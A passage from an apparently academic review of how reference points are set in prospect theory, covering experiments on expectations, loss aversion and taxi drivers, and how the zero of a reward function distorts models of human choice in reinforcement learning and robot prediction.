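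When there are several personal equilibria, Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people pick the best of the plans they know they would follow. Without this assumption, the theory often allows opposite choices.

Dean raises a related objection about framing effects. If the options alone determine what people expect, the theory can't explain the reversal between Problems 11 and 12, unless people happen to settle on different equilibria in the two cases. The theory can explain the reversal if the modeller treats the choice as a surprise, so that people who have just imagined a gift expect to keep it. That is plausible, but the modeller then has to decide what people expected before they were asked.

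### Counting zeros for money

Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2011), in *Reference Points and Effort Provision*, tested the theory by giving students the tedious job of counting the zeros in tables of 150 ones and zeros. The students earned 20 cents per correct table and could stop whenever they liked within an hour. Before starting, each student picked one of two envelopes, which stayed closed until the work was over. One envelope entitled the student to the money earned, and the other to a fixed payment, which was 3 euros for one group of 60 students and 7 euros for another.

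A student who cares only about money and effort should ignore the fixed payment, because working harder can't change it. The groups also shouldn't differ if the reference point is the status quo. But under Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, a student with 5 euros in earnings and a 7 euro fixed payment risks a disappointment of 2 euros. Each further table shrinks the possible disappointment until earnings reach 7 euros, and then increases it. With η at 1 and λ at 2, one more table is worth 15 cents to a student whose earnings are below the fixed payment and 5 cents to one whose earnings are above it, compared with 10 cents for both without gain-loss utility.

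Students with the lower fixed payment stopped at 7.37 euros on average, and those with the higher one at 9.22 euros. Many stopped at exactly the amount of their own fixed payment.

| | Fixed payment of 3 euros | Fixed payment of 7 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped at exactly 3 euros | 15.0% | 1.7% |
| Stopped at exactly 7 euros | 3.3% | 16.7% |

The students might have stopped at 3 euros just because they kept seeing the number 3. To check, Abeler and colleagues reworded the envelopes as "5 euros plus acquired earnings" and "8 euros", which removed the number but kept the reason to stop there. About as many students stopped at 3 euros as before (13.3 percent). Another version kept the number 3 on the screen but gave students their earnings whichever envelope they had picked. Stopping at 3 euros no longer protected them from disappointment, and only 3.3 percent did so.

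*Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?* (Heffetz, 2018) reports that a replication with 318 people found an effect only 36 percent as large as the original, which could easily have been due to chance. It also repeats Keith Ericson and Andreas Fuster's objection that students saw only one fixed payment, so they may have taken it as a hint about how much work the experimenters expected.

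*The Limits of Expectations-Based Reference Dependence* (Gneezy, Goette and colleagues, 2017) reports further versions, including three that largely avoid this problem. As Heffetz describes them, participants again had a 50 percent chance of receiving their earnings, but otherwise received either $14 or nothing. Everyone saw both amounts, and the experimenters varied only the chance of getting the $14, which was one, two or three in eight. Higher expectations should have made people work more, or at least no less. Instead, effort fell sharply from the first group to the second, then rose in the third to slightly above the first group's level.

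Heffetz knows of no model that easily explains this pattern. Personal equilibrium alone allows it, since several effort levels can each be an equilibrium at the same odds, but that is a poor defence of a theory meant to determine the reference point. If people choose the best plan they can follow through on, the theory makes a definite prediction, which this pattern contradicts.

### Why the experiments disagree

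Experiments on trading have also produced conflicting results. In a typical design, a coin flip assigns each person one of two items, such as a mug or a pen, and the person later chooses which to keep, knowing the probability that the choice will count. A person who will almost certainly go home with the assigned item should expect to keep it, and so become more attached to it. Ericson and Fuster found support for this prediction, while Heffetz and List did not. Smith (2018), in *Lagged Beliefs and Reference-Dependent Utility*, used a lottery to change what people expected and found no effect on how much they valued a good.

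Heffetz suspects that people in some experiments understood the odds without getting used to them, and so had participants take part in repeated demonstrations of the odds. Heffetz measured how much more often people chose an item when a coin flip had assigned it to them. The theory predicts a larger gap when the assignment will probably last. In earlier data and in sessions with an irrelevant demonstration, the gap was instead smaller, at 7 percentage points when the assignment would probably last and 21 when it probably wouldn't. After demonstrations of the relevant odds, the gaps were 20 and 2 points, as predicted. The pooled data cover 822 people. However, similar demonstrations made no clear difference to the zero-counting task, so failure to get used to the odds can't be the whole explanation.

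*De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. Earlier tests assumed that everyone is loss averse, but some people are gain-seeking, meaning that they weigh gains more heavily than losses (λ below 1). Higher expectations should make these people work less, so the average effect across both types could be positive, negative or close to zero.

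In one of their two experiments, 500 participants transcribed blurry Greek text. Campos-Mercade and colleagues first estimated each person's λ from how much work the person would do for a fixed wage, compared with an uncertain wage that had the same average. Participants then chose how much to work when there was a 50 percent chance of earning 20 cents per task. Otherwise, they would receive $20 or nothing regardless of effort. Under low expectations, the overall chance of the $20 was 5 percent, and under high expectations it was 45 percent. With η at 1, the theory gives these values for one more task:

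| | Low expectations | High expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-averse person (λ = 2) | 6 cents | 14 cents |
| Gain-seeking person (λ = 0.5) | 12 cents | 8 cents |

Among the 453 people whose choices allowed an estimate, about 71 percent were loss averse and 29 percent were gain-seeking. Effort was about 26 percent higher under high expectations, and the increase was larger for people with a higher loss-aversion coefficient, λ. The other experiment, with 1,024 people, used trading and found a similar relation. Gain-seeking people responded in the opposite direction to everyone else in one experiment, as the theory predicts, but in the same direction and less strongly in the other.

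This is the best recent evidence that expectations matter, and it helps explain why earlier averages conflicted. It is less decisive about individuals, because the correlation between a person's λ and the change in effort was only 0.18, and for half of the participants the data could not reliably show whether they were loss averse or gain-seeking. The estimates of λ also assume that expectations set the reference point, which is part of what the experiment was testing. Campos-Mercade and colleagues checked this assumption with simulations, and their main patterns held as long as expectations made up a substantial part of the reference point. They conclude that the status quo, attention and other influences probably matter too.

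### Game shows and taxi shifts

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually have to infer what people expected because they rarely know it. On the television show *Deal or No Deal*, a contestant owns a case containing an unknown prize, opens other cases to rule out prizes, and receives cash offers from a "bank". Kőszegi and Rabin cite a study that found that contestants turned down better offers after a few rounds of bad news. Those contestants may still have been comparing the offers with the prize they had hoped for earlier. The finding shows that past hopes persist, but not whether contestants had expected to win that prize or only aspired to.

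Taxi drivers have attracted more attention because they choose their own hours. Several studies found drivers who seemed to work towards a daily income, stopping early on days when they earned it quickly. Vincent Crawford and Juanjuan Meng used a driver's average earnings on each day of the week to estimate the driver's expectations. Abeler and colleagues report that Crawford and Meng found New York drivers had targets for both income and hours, close to those expectations.

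In a 2021 study of New York drivers, Neil Thakral and Linh Tô found that drivers were more likely to stop working after earning more, and that recent earnings had a stronger effect than money earned early in the shift. A fixed daily target can't explain that difference, because a dollar brings drivers equally close to the target whenever they earn it. Thakral and Tô propose that the reference point adjusts to earnings with a lag, so a driver who has an unexpectedly good morning comes to count on the extra money by the afternoon, and it no longer feels like a gain.

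### Sure options, goals and other people

Mellers and Yin (2023), in *Reference-Point Theory*, argue that people choosing between a gamble and a sure thing use the sure thing as their reference point. They also drop the assumption that the reference point feels neutral. In their account, people who like the sure option worry more about doing worse, while people who dislike it care more about doing better. Two people with the same options and the same reference point can therefore differ in their attitude to risk, and this difference can't be predicted from the status quo or an expectation alone.

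One of their studies gave the disease problem to 630 people and asked how they felt about each outcome. Choices showed the familiar reversal, as 82 percent chose the sure option when the problem described lives saved and 63 percent chose the gamble when it described lives lost. Across both versions, 80 percent of people who felt good about the sure outcome chose it, compared with 41 percent of those who felt bad about it. Hardly anyone treated the supposed zero points as neutral. People rated saving no lives at −4.52 on average, on a scale from −5 to 5.

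Mellers and Yin report that their theory correctly accounted for 83 percent of the choices in this study, against 73 percent for prospect theory. That comparison favours their theory too much, because their theory uses each person's own ratings of the two options, given after choosing, while the version of prospect theory they tested makes one prediction for everyone who reads the same wording. Their theory also doesn't explain what people compare the outcome with, though they must already be comparing it with something if "400 people will die" feels worse than "200 people will be saved".

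Using goals as reference points leads to different predictions from using expectations, because people can aim for more than they expect to achieve. A runner who hopes to finish in four hours but expects to take longer may feel a loss even when the race goes as expected. Mellers and colleagues asked people to imagine an exercise goal of 7 or 27 sit-ups and rate how they would feel about reaching it, beating it by five or missing it by five. People who felt good about reaching the goal reacted more strongly to missing it than to beating it, while those who felt bad about reaching it reacted more strongly to beating it.

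The same pattern appeared when people imagined a current salary. With a salary of $60,000, a $10,000 cut lowered their ratings by 3.88 points and a $10,000 rise lifted them by 1.56. With a salary of $20,000, the cut lowered them by only 1.49 points and the rise lifted them by 4.55. But when Mellers and colleagues asked other participants which change would cause the stronger emotion, most chose the cut at both salaries. A modeller could therefore reach a different view of loss aversion from ratings than from direct comparisons.

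If people judge their results against those of others, news of a colleague's larger raise can make an employee less happy with their own, even though the news changes neither the employee's pay nor their goals. Theories of risky choice seldom include this possibility, but experimenters guard against it. Abeler and colleagues had the students in their experiment arrive at least 20 minutes apart and work alone behind closed doors, so that nobody could use another student's progress as a standard.

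### What a human model has to allow for

No single reference point rule fits all of this evidence. Baillon and colleagues compare several rules using choices between gambles. A rule that works well for gambles may fail elsewhere, as the contrast between the trading and zero-counting experiments suggests. The wording of a task can also matter. März (2016), in *Framing, Expectations and Reference Points*, found that a change of framing altered which expectation people used by changing when they first focused on the decision.

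The delivery robot shows how this can mislead reward inference. Suppose two owners both have an η of 1 and a λ of 3, and both put the true penalty for a dropped parcel at 15. The first is used to the long way around the building, and the second is used to the crowded hall. Kőszegi and Rabin's theory gives these values:

| | Hall | Long way |
|---|---|---|
| Owner who expects the long way | 1.8 | 3.0 |
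| Owner who expects the hall | 0 | −5.7 |

Each owner sticks with the familiar route. A modeller who assumes that both maximise expected reward would infer that the first puts the penalty above 30 and the second below 30, even though both owners give it the same value.

The same mistake can happen with one owner over time. If building work closes the long way for a month, the first owner may get used to the hall and keep using it after the long way reopens. The modeller would then conclude that the owner now cared less about dropped parcels.

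## How the zero of a reward function becomes a reference point

The delivery robot's designer scored making no trip as 0, but nothing about the parcel's owner required that choice. Subtracting 10 from every total would give an instant, safe delivery a score of 0 and turn every real trip into a penalty. The robot would still take the same route, so the choice of zero doesn't matter until someone uses the same numbers to model a person.

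A modeller makes the zero of a reward function a reference point by putting the reward R into prospect theory's value function where x − r should be. A reward of 0 or more then has a value of R^a, and a negative reward has a value of −λ(−R)^a.

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) uses a formula of this kind to predict what people will do when they work with robots. The formula has no explicit reference point, so the outcome that the designer scored as 0 serves as one. Any penalty the designer wrote counts as a loss and gets the extra weight λ. In the robot example, moving the zero from no trip to an instant delivery changes which route the modelled owner prefers.

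### When adding a constant changes the best policy

Adding a constant c to every reward doesn't change the best policy for a program that maximises expected reward in an endless task with discounting. The same is true if the task always lasts T steps, because every policy's total rises by cT. But if the program can end an undiscounted task, adding c raises each policy's expected total by c times its expected number of steps. A positive constant therefore favours policies that keep going, and a negative one favours policies that stop early.

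A robot in a maze loses 1 for each step except the last, which takes it through the exit and earns 10. A short route gives −1, −1 and 10, a total of 8. A longer route gives −1 five times and then 10, a total of 5. If the designer adds 2 to every reward, the totals become 14 and 17, and the robot should take the longer route. Any constant above 1 reverses the ranking, because the longer route has three more steps and its original total is 3 lower.

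The reversal happens because the designer added a constant to every reward except the zero that follows the exit, which changes how finishing compares with carrying on. By convention, an agent that has finished collects nothing more. Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, describe tasks of this type as ending in a "reward-free" state. If the robot also received the constant at every step after the exit, with discounting to keep the sum finite, the original ranking would return.

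Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory*, make a similar assumption about tasks that may never finish. They assign a value of 0 to a path that reaches no target, although they note that any other number would do. In a prospect-theory model, this default makes never reaching a target a neutral outcome, even for a person who was counting on reaching one.

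### One choice with three zeros

In prospect theory, the zero matters even when the length of the task is fixed. Suppose a person chooses once between a sure reward of 2 and an even chance of 0 or 4. Both options average 2, so someone who maximises expected reward is indifferent, and stays indifferent if the designer subtracts the same number from every reward. The table gives the prospect-theory values with a = 0.88, λ = 2.25 and no probability weighting. The last column uses the logistic rule with σ = 1.

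| Rewards | Value of the sure reward | Value of the gamble | Better option | Chance of choosing the sure reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written: 2, or 0 or 4 | 1.84 | 1.69 | Sure reward | 54% |
| Minus 4: −2, or −4 or 0 | −4.14 | −3.81 | Gamble | 42% |
| Minus 2: 0, or −2 or 2 | 0 | −1.15 | Sure reward | 76% |

As written, the choice contains no losses, so diminishing sensitivity favours the sure reward. After the designer subtracts 4, the choice contains no gains, so diminishing sensitivity favours the gamble. Loss aversion again plays no part in the reversal, but it explains why the sure option is preferred in the last row, where the gamble offers a gain of 2 or a loss of 2. If λ were 1, that row would be a tie.

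Subtracting 4 from every reward has the same effect as leaving the rewards unchanged and setting the reference point r to 4. The modelled person takes the sure reward when the amount subtracted is no more than about 3.3, and gambles when it is larger.

The reversal resembles the one in Problems 11 and 12, but there people had a reason to change their reference point, since they imagined receiving a larger gift. In the table, the person's situation stays the same, and the model predicts a different choice because the designer chose a different zero for the reward function.

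Changing the unit of reward does less harm than moving its zero. Doubling every reward multiplies every prospect-theory value by 2^0.88, or 1.84, so the ranking of options stays the same, though choices become less noisy unless σ changes too.

In long tasks, a small shift in the reward at each step can move the reference point a long way. If the modeller applies the value function to the total reward, adding 1 to the reward at each of 100 steps has the same effect as lowering the reference point r by 100. If the task can end early, the shift also gives paths of different lengths different reference points. A person who takes 50 steps then has a higher reference point than a person who takes 100, because the shift lowers r by only 50 for the shorter path.

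### Each step or the total

After choosing a zero, a modeller still has to decide which numbers to pass through the value function. For example, the short route through the maze gives rewards of −1, −1 and 10. The route is worth about 3.09 (−2.25 − 2.25 + 7.59) if the person judges each reward separately and adds up the results, but 6.23 if the person judges the total of 8.

A third, intermediate method works backwards from the end. It values the last reward at 7.59, adds the −1 before it, applies the value function to the sum, and repeats this for the first step. Brihaye and colleagues call methods that apply the function at every transition "nested". The next table compares the route with a single reward of 4, which is worth 3.39 under all three methods.

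| How the model uses the value function | Value of −1, −1 and 10 | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|
| On each reward, then adds | 3.09 | Single reward of 4 |
| Nested | 3.57 | Maze route |
| On the total | 6.23 | Maze route |

A person who judges each reward separately chooses a total reward of 4 over a total of 8. That preference also depends on how finely the designer divides time. If the designer records the two steps before the exit as one penalty of −2, the separate values add up to 3.44, and the person prefers the maze route instead.

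Even a modeller who uses totals has to specify when counting starts. Suppose the person has already lost 4 and now faces the choice between a sure 2 and an even chance of 0 or 4. If the count starts now, the options are all gains, and the person takes the sure 2. If the count starts at the beginning of the task, the sure option gives a total of −2 and the gamble gives −4 or 0. These are the rewards in the second row of the earlier table, so the person gambles. A policy that suits someone who counts from the beginning therefore has to keep track of past rewards as well as the present state.

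Convenience often influences this decision. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms use the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of a state from the next reward and the value of the next state. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the prospect-theory value of a total reward has no such equation, while an earlier method that transformed each period's cost kept one. They keep the total and adjust the policy directly, simulating whole episodes and making the actions that led to better ones more likely. Other models apply the value function to temporal-difference errors. Each error is the reward a learner just received plus what it now expects, minus what it expected before, so zero means that things went as expected.

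The psychological evidence doesn't clearly favour either extreme. Most people in Tversky and Kahneman's problem with two simultaneous decisions seem to have judged each decision separately. Earlier earnings had some effect on the New York taxi drivers, but recent earnings had more.

### Reference points that researchers chose on purpose

Prashanth and colleagues, who describe their work as the first to combine cumulative prospect theory with reinforcement learning, chose a reference point rather than accepting an arbitrary zero. They simulated a road network in which a program controls the traffic lights, and compared each driver's delay with the delay on the same path under lights with a fixed schedule. A shorter delay counts as a gain and a longer one as a loss. If they had used the delay itself as a negative reward, with zero as the reference point, every trip with any waiting would have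 been a loss, and nothing in the reward would have distinguished a familiar delay from an unusual one.

Prashanth and colleagues gave the simulated drivers Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters and compared three programs. The first optimised the full prospect-theory value, the second used the value function without decision weights, and the third minimised the average delay. The programs ranked in that order by prospect-theory value in 100 test simulations, as expected, since only the first was optimising that score. No drivers said whether the old schedule was their standard of comparison, which is a reasonable guess for commuters who know the road but a poor one for visitors.

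Lepel and Barakat include the reference point in their value function as a separate number, x₀, and treat it as known. In one simulation, a program chooses between a sure 2 and an even chance of 5 or 0. Another flips all the signs. With x₀ at 0 in both, a program that maximises prospect-theory value learns to choose the sure option for gains and the gamble for losses. Flipping the signs also reverses which option has the higher average, so these simulations change more than the zero. Subtracting 5 from the original rewards moves only the zero, and the program would still switch to the gamble, because the same value function (with an exponent of 0.6 and a λ of 2.5) gives the gamble a value of −3.28 and the sure option −4.83.

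They also varied x₀ in a simulation of Bitcoin trading, and the programs reached higher prospect-theory values when x₀ was lower. But lowering x₀ raises the value of every possible result, so the score would rise even if the program made the same trades, and the result doesn't show that a low reference point improves trading. Their example of a patient in pain is more informative. A fall in pain from 7 to 5 brings a patient whose reference point is 5 back to normal, but leaves a patient whose reference point is 3 with a loss. A reward function that scores pain on a single scale gives both patients the same score.

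Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020), in *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, set the reference point to 0 "without loss of generality". That is correct if the modeller has first subtracted the person's real reference point from every outcome. In their simulations, however, they choose the rewards to meet a mathematical requirement. Their algorithm finds the value of each state by repeated updating, and they prove that the updates converge if every reward is at least 1. In that range, the slope of the curve R^a is at most a, so each update shrinks the remaining error. Closer to 0, the slope grows without limit.

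They simulate two people who are trying to leave a room by different doors without bumping into each other. To meet the requirement, they give each person a reward of 1 for a collision and more than 1 for any other step. A collision therefore counts as a small gain. No outcome is a loss, so λ never enters the calculation and the simulated people can't be loss averse. Their attitude to risk comes entirely from the curve for gains and the decision weights.

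### Robots that predict cautious people

In one test of their model, Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people recruited online to imagine returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Stopping would make them late and cost them a fine, while running a red light would cost them a $500 ticket. The chance that the light would turn red was 95 percent in some versions and 5 percent in others. Most people stopped in both, although accelerating was cheaper on average when the chance was 5 percent.

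They fitted the prospect-theory model and the logistic rule to these choices and measured the mismatch between the predicted and actual shares on a logarithmic scale, where lower is better. Prospect theory scored −5.7 and the logistic rule −3.3. Prospect theory's whole advantage came from the versions with a 5 percent chance. The logistic rule can't predict that most people will choose the option with the lower expected reward, so any model without that restriction would have had an advantage in those versions.

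In the fitted model, drivers are cautious because they overestimate both the chance of a red light and its cost. A different reference point would explain the caution even if drivers judged the chance correctly. Suppose the late fine is $30. If the reference point is paying no fines, stopping has a value of −44.9 and accelerating has a value of −26.7 with undistorted probabilities, so a driver stops only if they overestimate the 5 percent chance of a red light. But a driver who takes the late fine for granted sees accelerating as a likely gain of $30 with a small risk of losing $470. Accelerating then has a value of −6.3, against 0 for stopping, so loss aversion alone is enough to make the driver stop.

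In another study, a person and a robot arm stacked cups together. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80 percent of the time, for an average of 21. Most of the 50 people who answered online preferred the stable tower. Prospect theory fit their choices better, with a mismatch score of −8.7 compared with −1.3 for the logistic rule, which could at best predict an even split.

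Here the zero is a collapsed tower, so a collapse doesn't count as a loss. With that zero and Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters, including the decision weights, the stable tower has a value of 14.0 and the unstable one 15.7, which wrongly predicts that people prefer the unstable tower. If people treat the sure 20 points as already theirs, the stable tower has a value of 0 and the unstable one −8.0, which correctly predicts that they prefer the stable tower. Kwon and colleagues' model still fitted the data because they estimated its parameters from people's choices, and those parameters may have compensated for a misplaced reference point.

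The predictions were still useful, because a robot that only has to stay out of a person's way must predict which tower the person will build, but not the reason for the choice. Ten people then built towers with a real robot arm and chose the stable tower in 75 percent of trials. A robot that used the logistic rule often reached for the cup the person wanted. With the prospect-theory robot, people finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance.

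Kwon and colleagues gave the model a harder test with a pair of maze games, fitting it to each player's moves in one game and using it to predict their moves in the other. It predicted better than the logistic rule across 17 players, 12 of whom gave up a sure reward of 2 for a 5 percent chance of 25. The players could see the reward on every square, including negative rewards, and the people who stacked cups knew the points for each tower. There is more reason to treat the designer's zero as a person's reference point when the person can see it, which is not the case for a step penalty inside a robot's software.

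### Reference points that move during a game

Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, let the reference point change with experience. They simulate repeated games between programs that maximise average reward, which stand for AI systems, and players with prospect-theory values, which stand for people. A prospect-theory player's reference point follows a running average of its own payoffs, its expected payoff, or a running average of its opponent's payoffs. No people took part, and the researchers don't offer the simulations as predictions of human behaviour.

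Every run starts with a reference point of 0, so the payoff table determines whether players' first payoffs count as gains or losses. In the study's Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, the payoffs run from −3 to 0, so none is a gain at first. Its Stag Hunt, where both players do best by cooperating but cooperating alone gives a payoff of 0, has payoffs from 0 to 3 and therefore no initial losses. This soon changes because the reference point is a running average that moves 5 percent of the way to the latest payoff each round. A player who keeps receiving −2 has a reference point of about −1 after 14 rounds of a 50,000-round run.

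If a model's reference point follows the running average of payoffs, the designer's choice of zero should not matter in the long run. When the designer adds 10 to every payoff, the average eventually rises by 10, and gains and losses return to their old sizes. The published algorithm seems to lack this property for players who learn as they go. It subtracts a player's long-run average payoff before storing the value of each action, then subtracts a reference point based on the original payoffs from the stored value. Adding 10 to every payoff leaves the stored values unchanged but raises the reference point by 10, so the final value of every action falls by 10.

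The reference point hardly matters for players who know the payoff table from the start. They predict the opponent's best reply to each action and compare the resulting payoffs as if they were certain, and a larger sure payoff has a higher value than a smaller one from any reference point. Consistent with this, two such players always betrayed each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whichever rule set their reference points. A learning player whose reference point followed the opponent's payoffs cooperated about 10 percent of the time against a player who knew the table, and Waldner and colleagues could not explain why.

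### When the size of a penalty makes no difference

All these models assume that people respond more strongly to larger losses. An experiment by Jan Kubanek, Lawrence Snyder and Richard Abrams, published in 2015, casts doubt on that for small penalties. Neuroscience News' *Study Finds Punishment May Guide Behavior More Effectively Than Reward* describes how 88 students judged whether they had heard more clicks in the left or right ear, or seen more flashes on the left or right of a screen. The difference was often too small for them to be sure. After each answer, a randomly chosen token worth between 5 and 25 cents appeared. Students won that amount if they were right and lost it if they were wrong.

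Students who had just won tended to repeat their answer, especially after larger rewards. Students who had just lost tended to switch, but they switched about as often after losing 5 cents as after losing 25. Under prospect theory with an exponent of 0.88, the larger loss should feel about four times as bad as the smaller one. Kubanek and colleagues concluded that a penalty differs from a reward in more than sign and weight.

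Neuroscience News also reports that losses had two to three times as much influence as gains. If the effect of a reward grows with its size and the effect of a penalty doesn't, this ratio must be higher at 5 cents than at 25, so no single λ can describe both amounts.

Perhaps the size of a loss didn't matter because students took any loss as a sign that they had answered wrongly. But they could also have taken any win as a sign that they had answered correctly, and the size of a win did matter. The stakes were also tiny, and the experiment measured how students reacted to the last outcome, not how they would choose between gambles with known odds.

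If people react this way to small penalties, the position of the zero matters even more than prospect theory implies. The prospect-theory curve has a kink at zero but no jump, so changing a reward from 1 to −1 changes its value only modestly. In a model of these students, the same change would replace a weak tendency to repeat an action with a full-strength tendency to avoid it.

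## What is lost when the reference point is fixed in advance

A modeller who fixes a person's reference point by hand may get the person's values wrong, because any effect of the true reference point has to show up somewhere else in the model. The modeller also gives up the chance to learn the reference point, which can reveal what the person expected, was used to or felt entitled to.

### A perfect fit with the wrong values

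Suppose a person can choose between a sure 20 and an even chance of 10 or 40. The person uses the sure 20 as the reference point, has a λ of 2 and shows no diminishing sensitivity, so each unit of gain adds 1 to the value and each unit of loss subtracts 2. Measured from 20, the gamble is an even chance of losing 10 (a value of −20) or gaining 20 (a value of 20). These values average to 0, which is also the value of the sure 20, so the person is indifferent.

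A modeller who has fixed the reference point at 0 treats every outcome as a gain. Loss aversion can't explain the indifference, since λ applies only to losses, so the modeller has to attribute it to the shape of the utility curve for gains. Logarithmic utility fits exactly, because 20 is twice 10 and 40 is twice 20, so the logarithm of 20 is halfway between the logarithms of 10 and 40. The modeller concludes that each extra unit of money matters much less to this person than the one before, when every unit of gain actually matters equally.

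The table shows how the inferred model does on other choices. In each case, the person takes the sure amount as the reference point.

| Sure amount | Even gamble | What the person prefers | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 or 40 | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| 200 | 100 or 400 | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| 120 | 110 or 140 | Indifferent | The gamble, which it values at about 124 |
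| 12 | 1 or 100 | The gamble | The sure 12, because it values the gamble at 10 |

Adding 100 to every amount exposes the mistake, but multiplying every amount by 10 doesn't, so a modeller who tested the model only on scaled-up versions of the first choice would never notice it. The last row shows that the model can also err in the opposite direction. A program that used it to choose for the person would turn down a gamble that averages 50.5 in favour of a sure 12.

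The first choice alone wouldn't have solved the problem, even if the reference point were allowed to vary, because a reference point of 15 and a λ of 3 fit that choice just as well. But if the reference point had stayed at 15, all the amounts in the third row would have been gains and the person would have taken the gamble, so the first and third rows together rule out that explanation.

A modeller can also infer loss aversion in someone who has none. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) studies a decision-maker who values every unit of money equally but is permanently ruined if the money runs out. In one version, the safe action adds 1, and the risky action adds 24 with probability 0.65 and subtracts 30 otherwise, for an average gain of 5.1. The best policy is to take the safe action whenever the decision-maker has less than about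 30, because a single loss would then cause ruin. A modeller who took current wealth as the reference point and overlooked the risk of ruin would infer a loss-aversion coefficient λ of at least 1.39 from those choices.

When Chen reverses the trend, so that both actions lose money on average, the best policy near ruin is to gamble. The decision-maker then looks like someone who avoids risk among gains and seeks it among losses. Chen doesn't claim that this explains human behaviour, and far from ruin the first decision-maker takes the risky action every time. But this resemblance is a reasonable worry for anyone who infers preferences from the choices of people with little money to spare.

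### What a choice reveals besides values

Information theory can measure both losses in bits. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average amount that learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. I(X;Y|Z) is the same quantity for someone who already knows Z.

Let T be a person's values, R the reference point and B the behaviour that a modeller observes. Suppose that T and R are independent beforehand, so that knowing one says nothing about the other. What behaviour reveals about the two together splits into two parts:

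I(B;T,R) = I(B;R) + I(B;T|R)

Behaviour provides information about a person's reference point and, once that is known, further information about their values. A modeller who treats the reference point as settled never collects the information about the reference point.

A second formula gives the price of not knowing R:

I(T;B) = I(T;B|R) − I(T;R|B)

This holds because R and B together give the same total information about T, whichever is learned first. If R comes first, it gives no information about T, and B then adds I(T;B|R). If B comes first, it gives I(T;B), and R then adds I(T;R|B).

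The delivery robot gives a small example. Suppose that an owner puts the penalty for a dropped parcel at either 15 or 60, and that building work has forced half of the owners to use the crowded hall for the past month, whatever their penalty. The others are used to the long way. All four combinations are equally likely. With Kőszegi and Rabin's theory and a λ of 3, as before, the owners choose these routes once both are open:

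| | Used to the long way | Used to the hall |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 15 | Long way | Hall |
| Penalty of 60 | Long way | Long way |

Only one kind of owner goes through the hall, so a trip that way shows both what the owner is used to and what the penalty is, while a trip the long way leaves three possibilities. On average, one trip gives 0.81 bits of information about the owner, of which 0.31 concern what the owner is used to and 0.50 concern the penalty once that is known. A modeller who doesn't know what the owner is used to learns only 0.31 bits about the penalty, 0.19 fewer than one who does.

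That loss is small, and a modeller who keeps both possibilities open loses nothing more. Fixing the wrong reference point is worse. A modeller who assumes that every owner is used to the hall will take a trip the long way as proof that the penalty is 60, and will be wrong about one third of the owners who make that trip. If the modeller instead assumes that every owner is used to the long way, they will learn nothing from such a trip and will be unable to explain why an owner takes the hall.

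Information about R inferred from behaviour can be useful in itself. A robot that has inferred which route its owner expects to take can predict which delays will annoy the owner. If an employee reacts to a 5 percent raise as a loss, a manager may have promised 10 percent.

In practice, T and R are often related. Owners who dread a dropped parcel will usually have chosen the long way in the past, and so be used to it. The reference point is then evidence about their values even before the modeller sees any new behaviour, and the second formula gains an extra term, I(T;R), on the right. A modeller who ignores the reference point loses that evidence.

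### Simulated people with known biases

Chan and colleagues measured how much an observer loses by using the wrong human model. They simulated people because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check an inference. Each simulated person planned with a Bellman equation that the researchers had altered in one part to represent one of eight biases, including random noise, optimism, an illusion of control over chance events and several kinds of short-sightedness.

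For loss aversion, which they call prospect bias, they replaced each reward r with

f(r) = log(1 + r) when r is 0 or more

f(r) = −c·log(1 + |r|) when r is below 0

The number c corresponds to λ. The function's reference point is the designer's zero, and the simulated person applies the function to each step separately and adds up the results.

The main test used 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and two actions. An action led to one of two randomly chosen states. Leaving any of three particular states earned an unknown reward, and every other reward was 0. Each unknown reward could take four values, so there were 64 possible reward functions. An observer watched 3, 15 or 30 steps and used Bayes' rule to update a belief about which of the 64 was true. The score was the log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the observer gave to the true function.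 Lower is better, and spreading belief evenly over all 64 scores 4.16.

Surprisingly, when the observer knew the bias, seven of the eight biases could make the inference better than it was for a perfectly rational person. Optimism helped most after 30 steps. Chan and colleagues explain that rational people with different rewards often do the same thing. If one action earns a positive reward and the other earns nothing, a rational person always takes the first, whether it earns 1 or 100. If the person chooses noisily, the observer can also infer the size of the reward from their choices.

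In a driving simulation, a driver merging into traffic had one of four preferences about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their preference, so an observer could infer almost nothing about it from their behaviour. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead sometimes overtook by leaving the road, but only if they cared enough about speed. This difference in behaviour halved the observer's log loss.

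The second result, which matters more for reference points, is that inference could be worse than no inference when the observer treated biased people as merely noisy. Under Bayes' rule, each observed step raises the odds of the rewards that best explain it under the observer's model. If that model is wrong, more data can make the observer more confident in the wrong answer. An observer who is 99.9 percent sure of one wrong reward function, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the others, has a log loss of about 11, far above the 4.16 for an observer who has seen no behaviour. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far off to notice. The observer assumes that the person saw both and concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good.

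In many cases, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but got its strength wrong still did better than one who assumed random noise.

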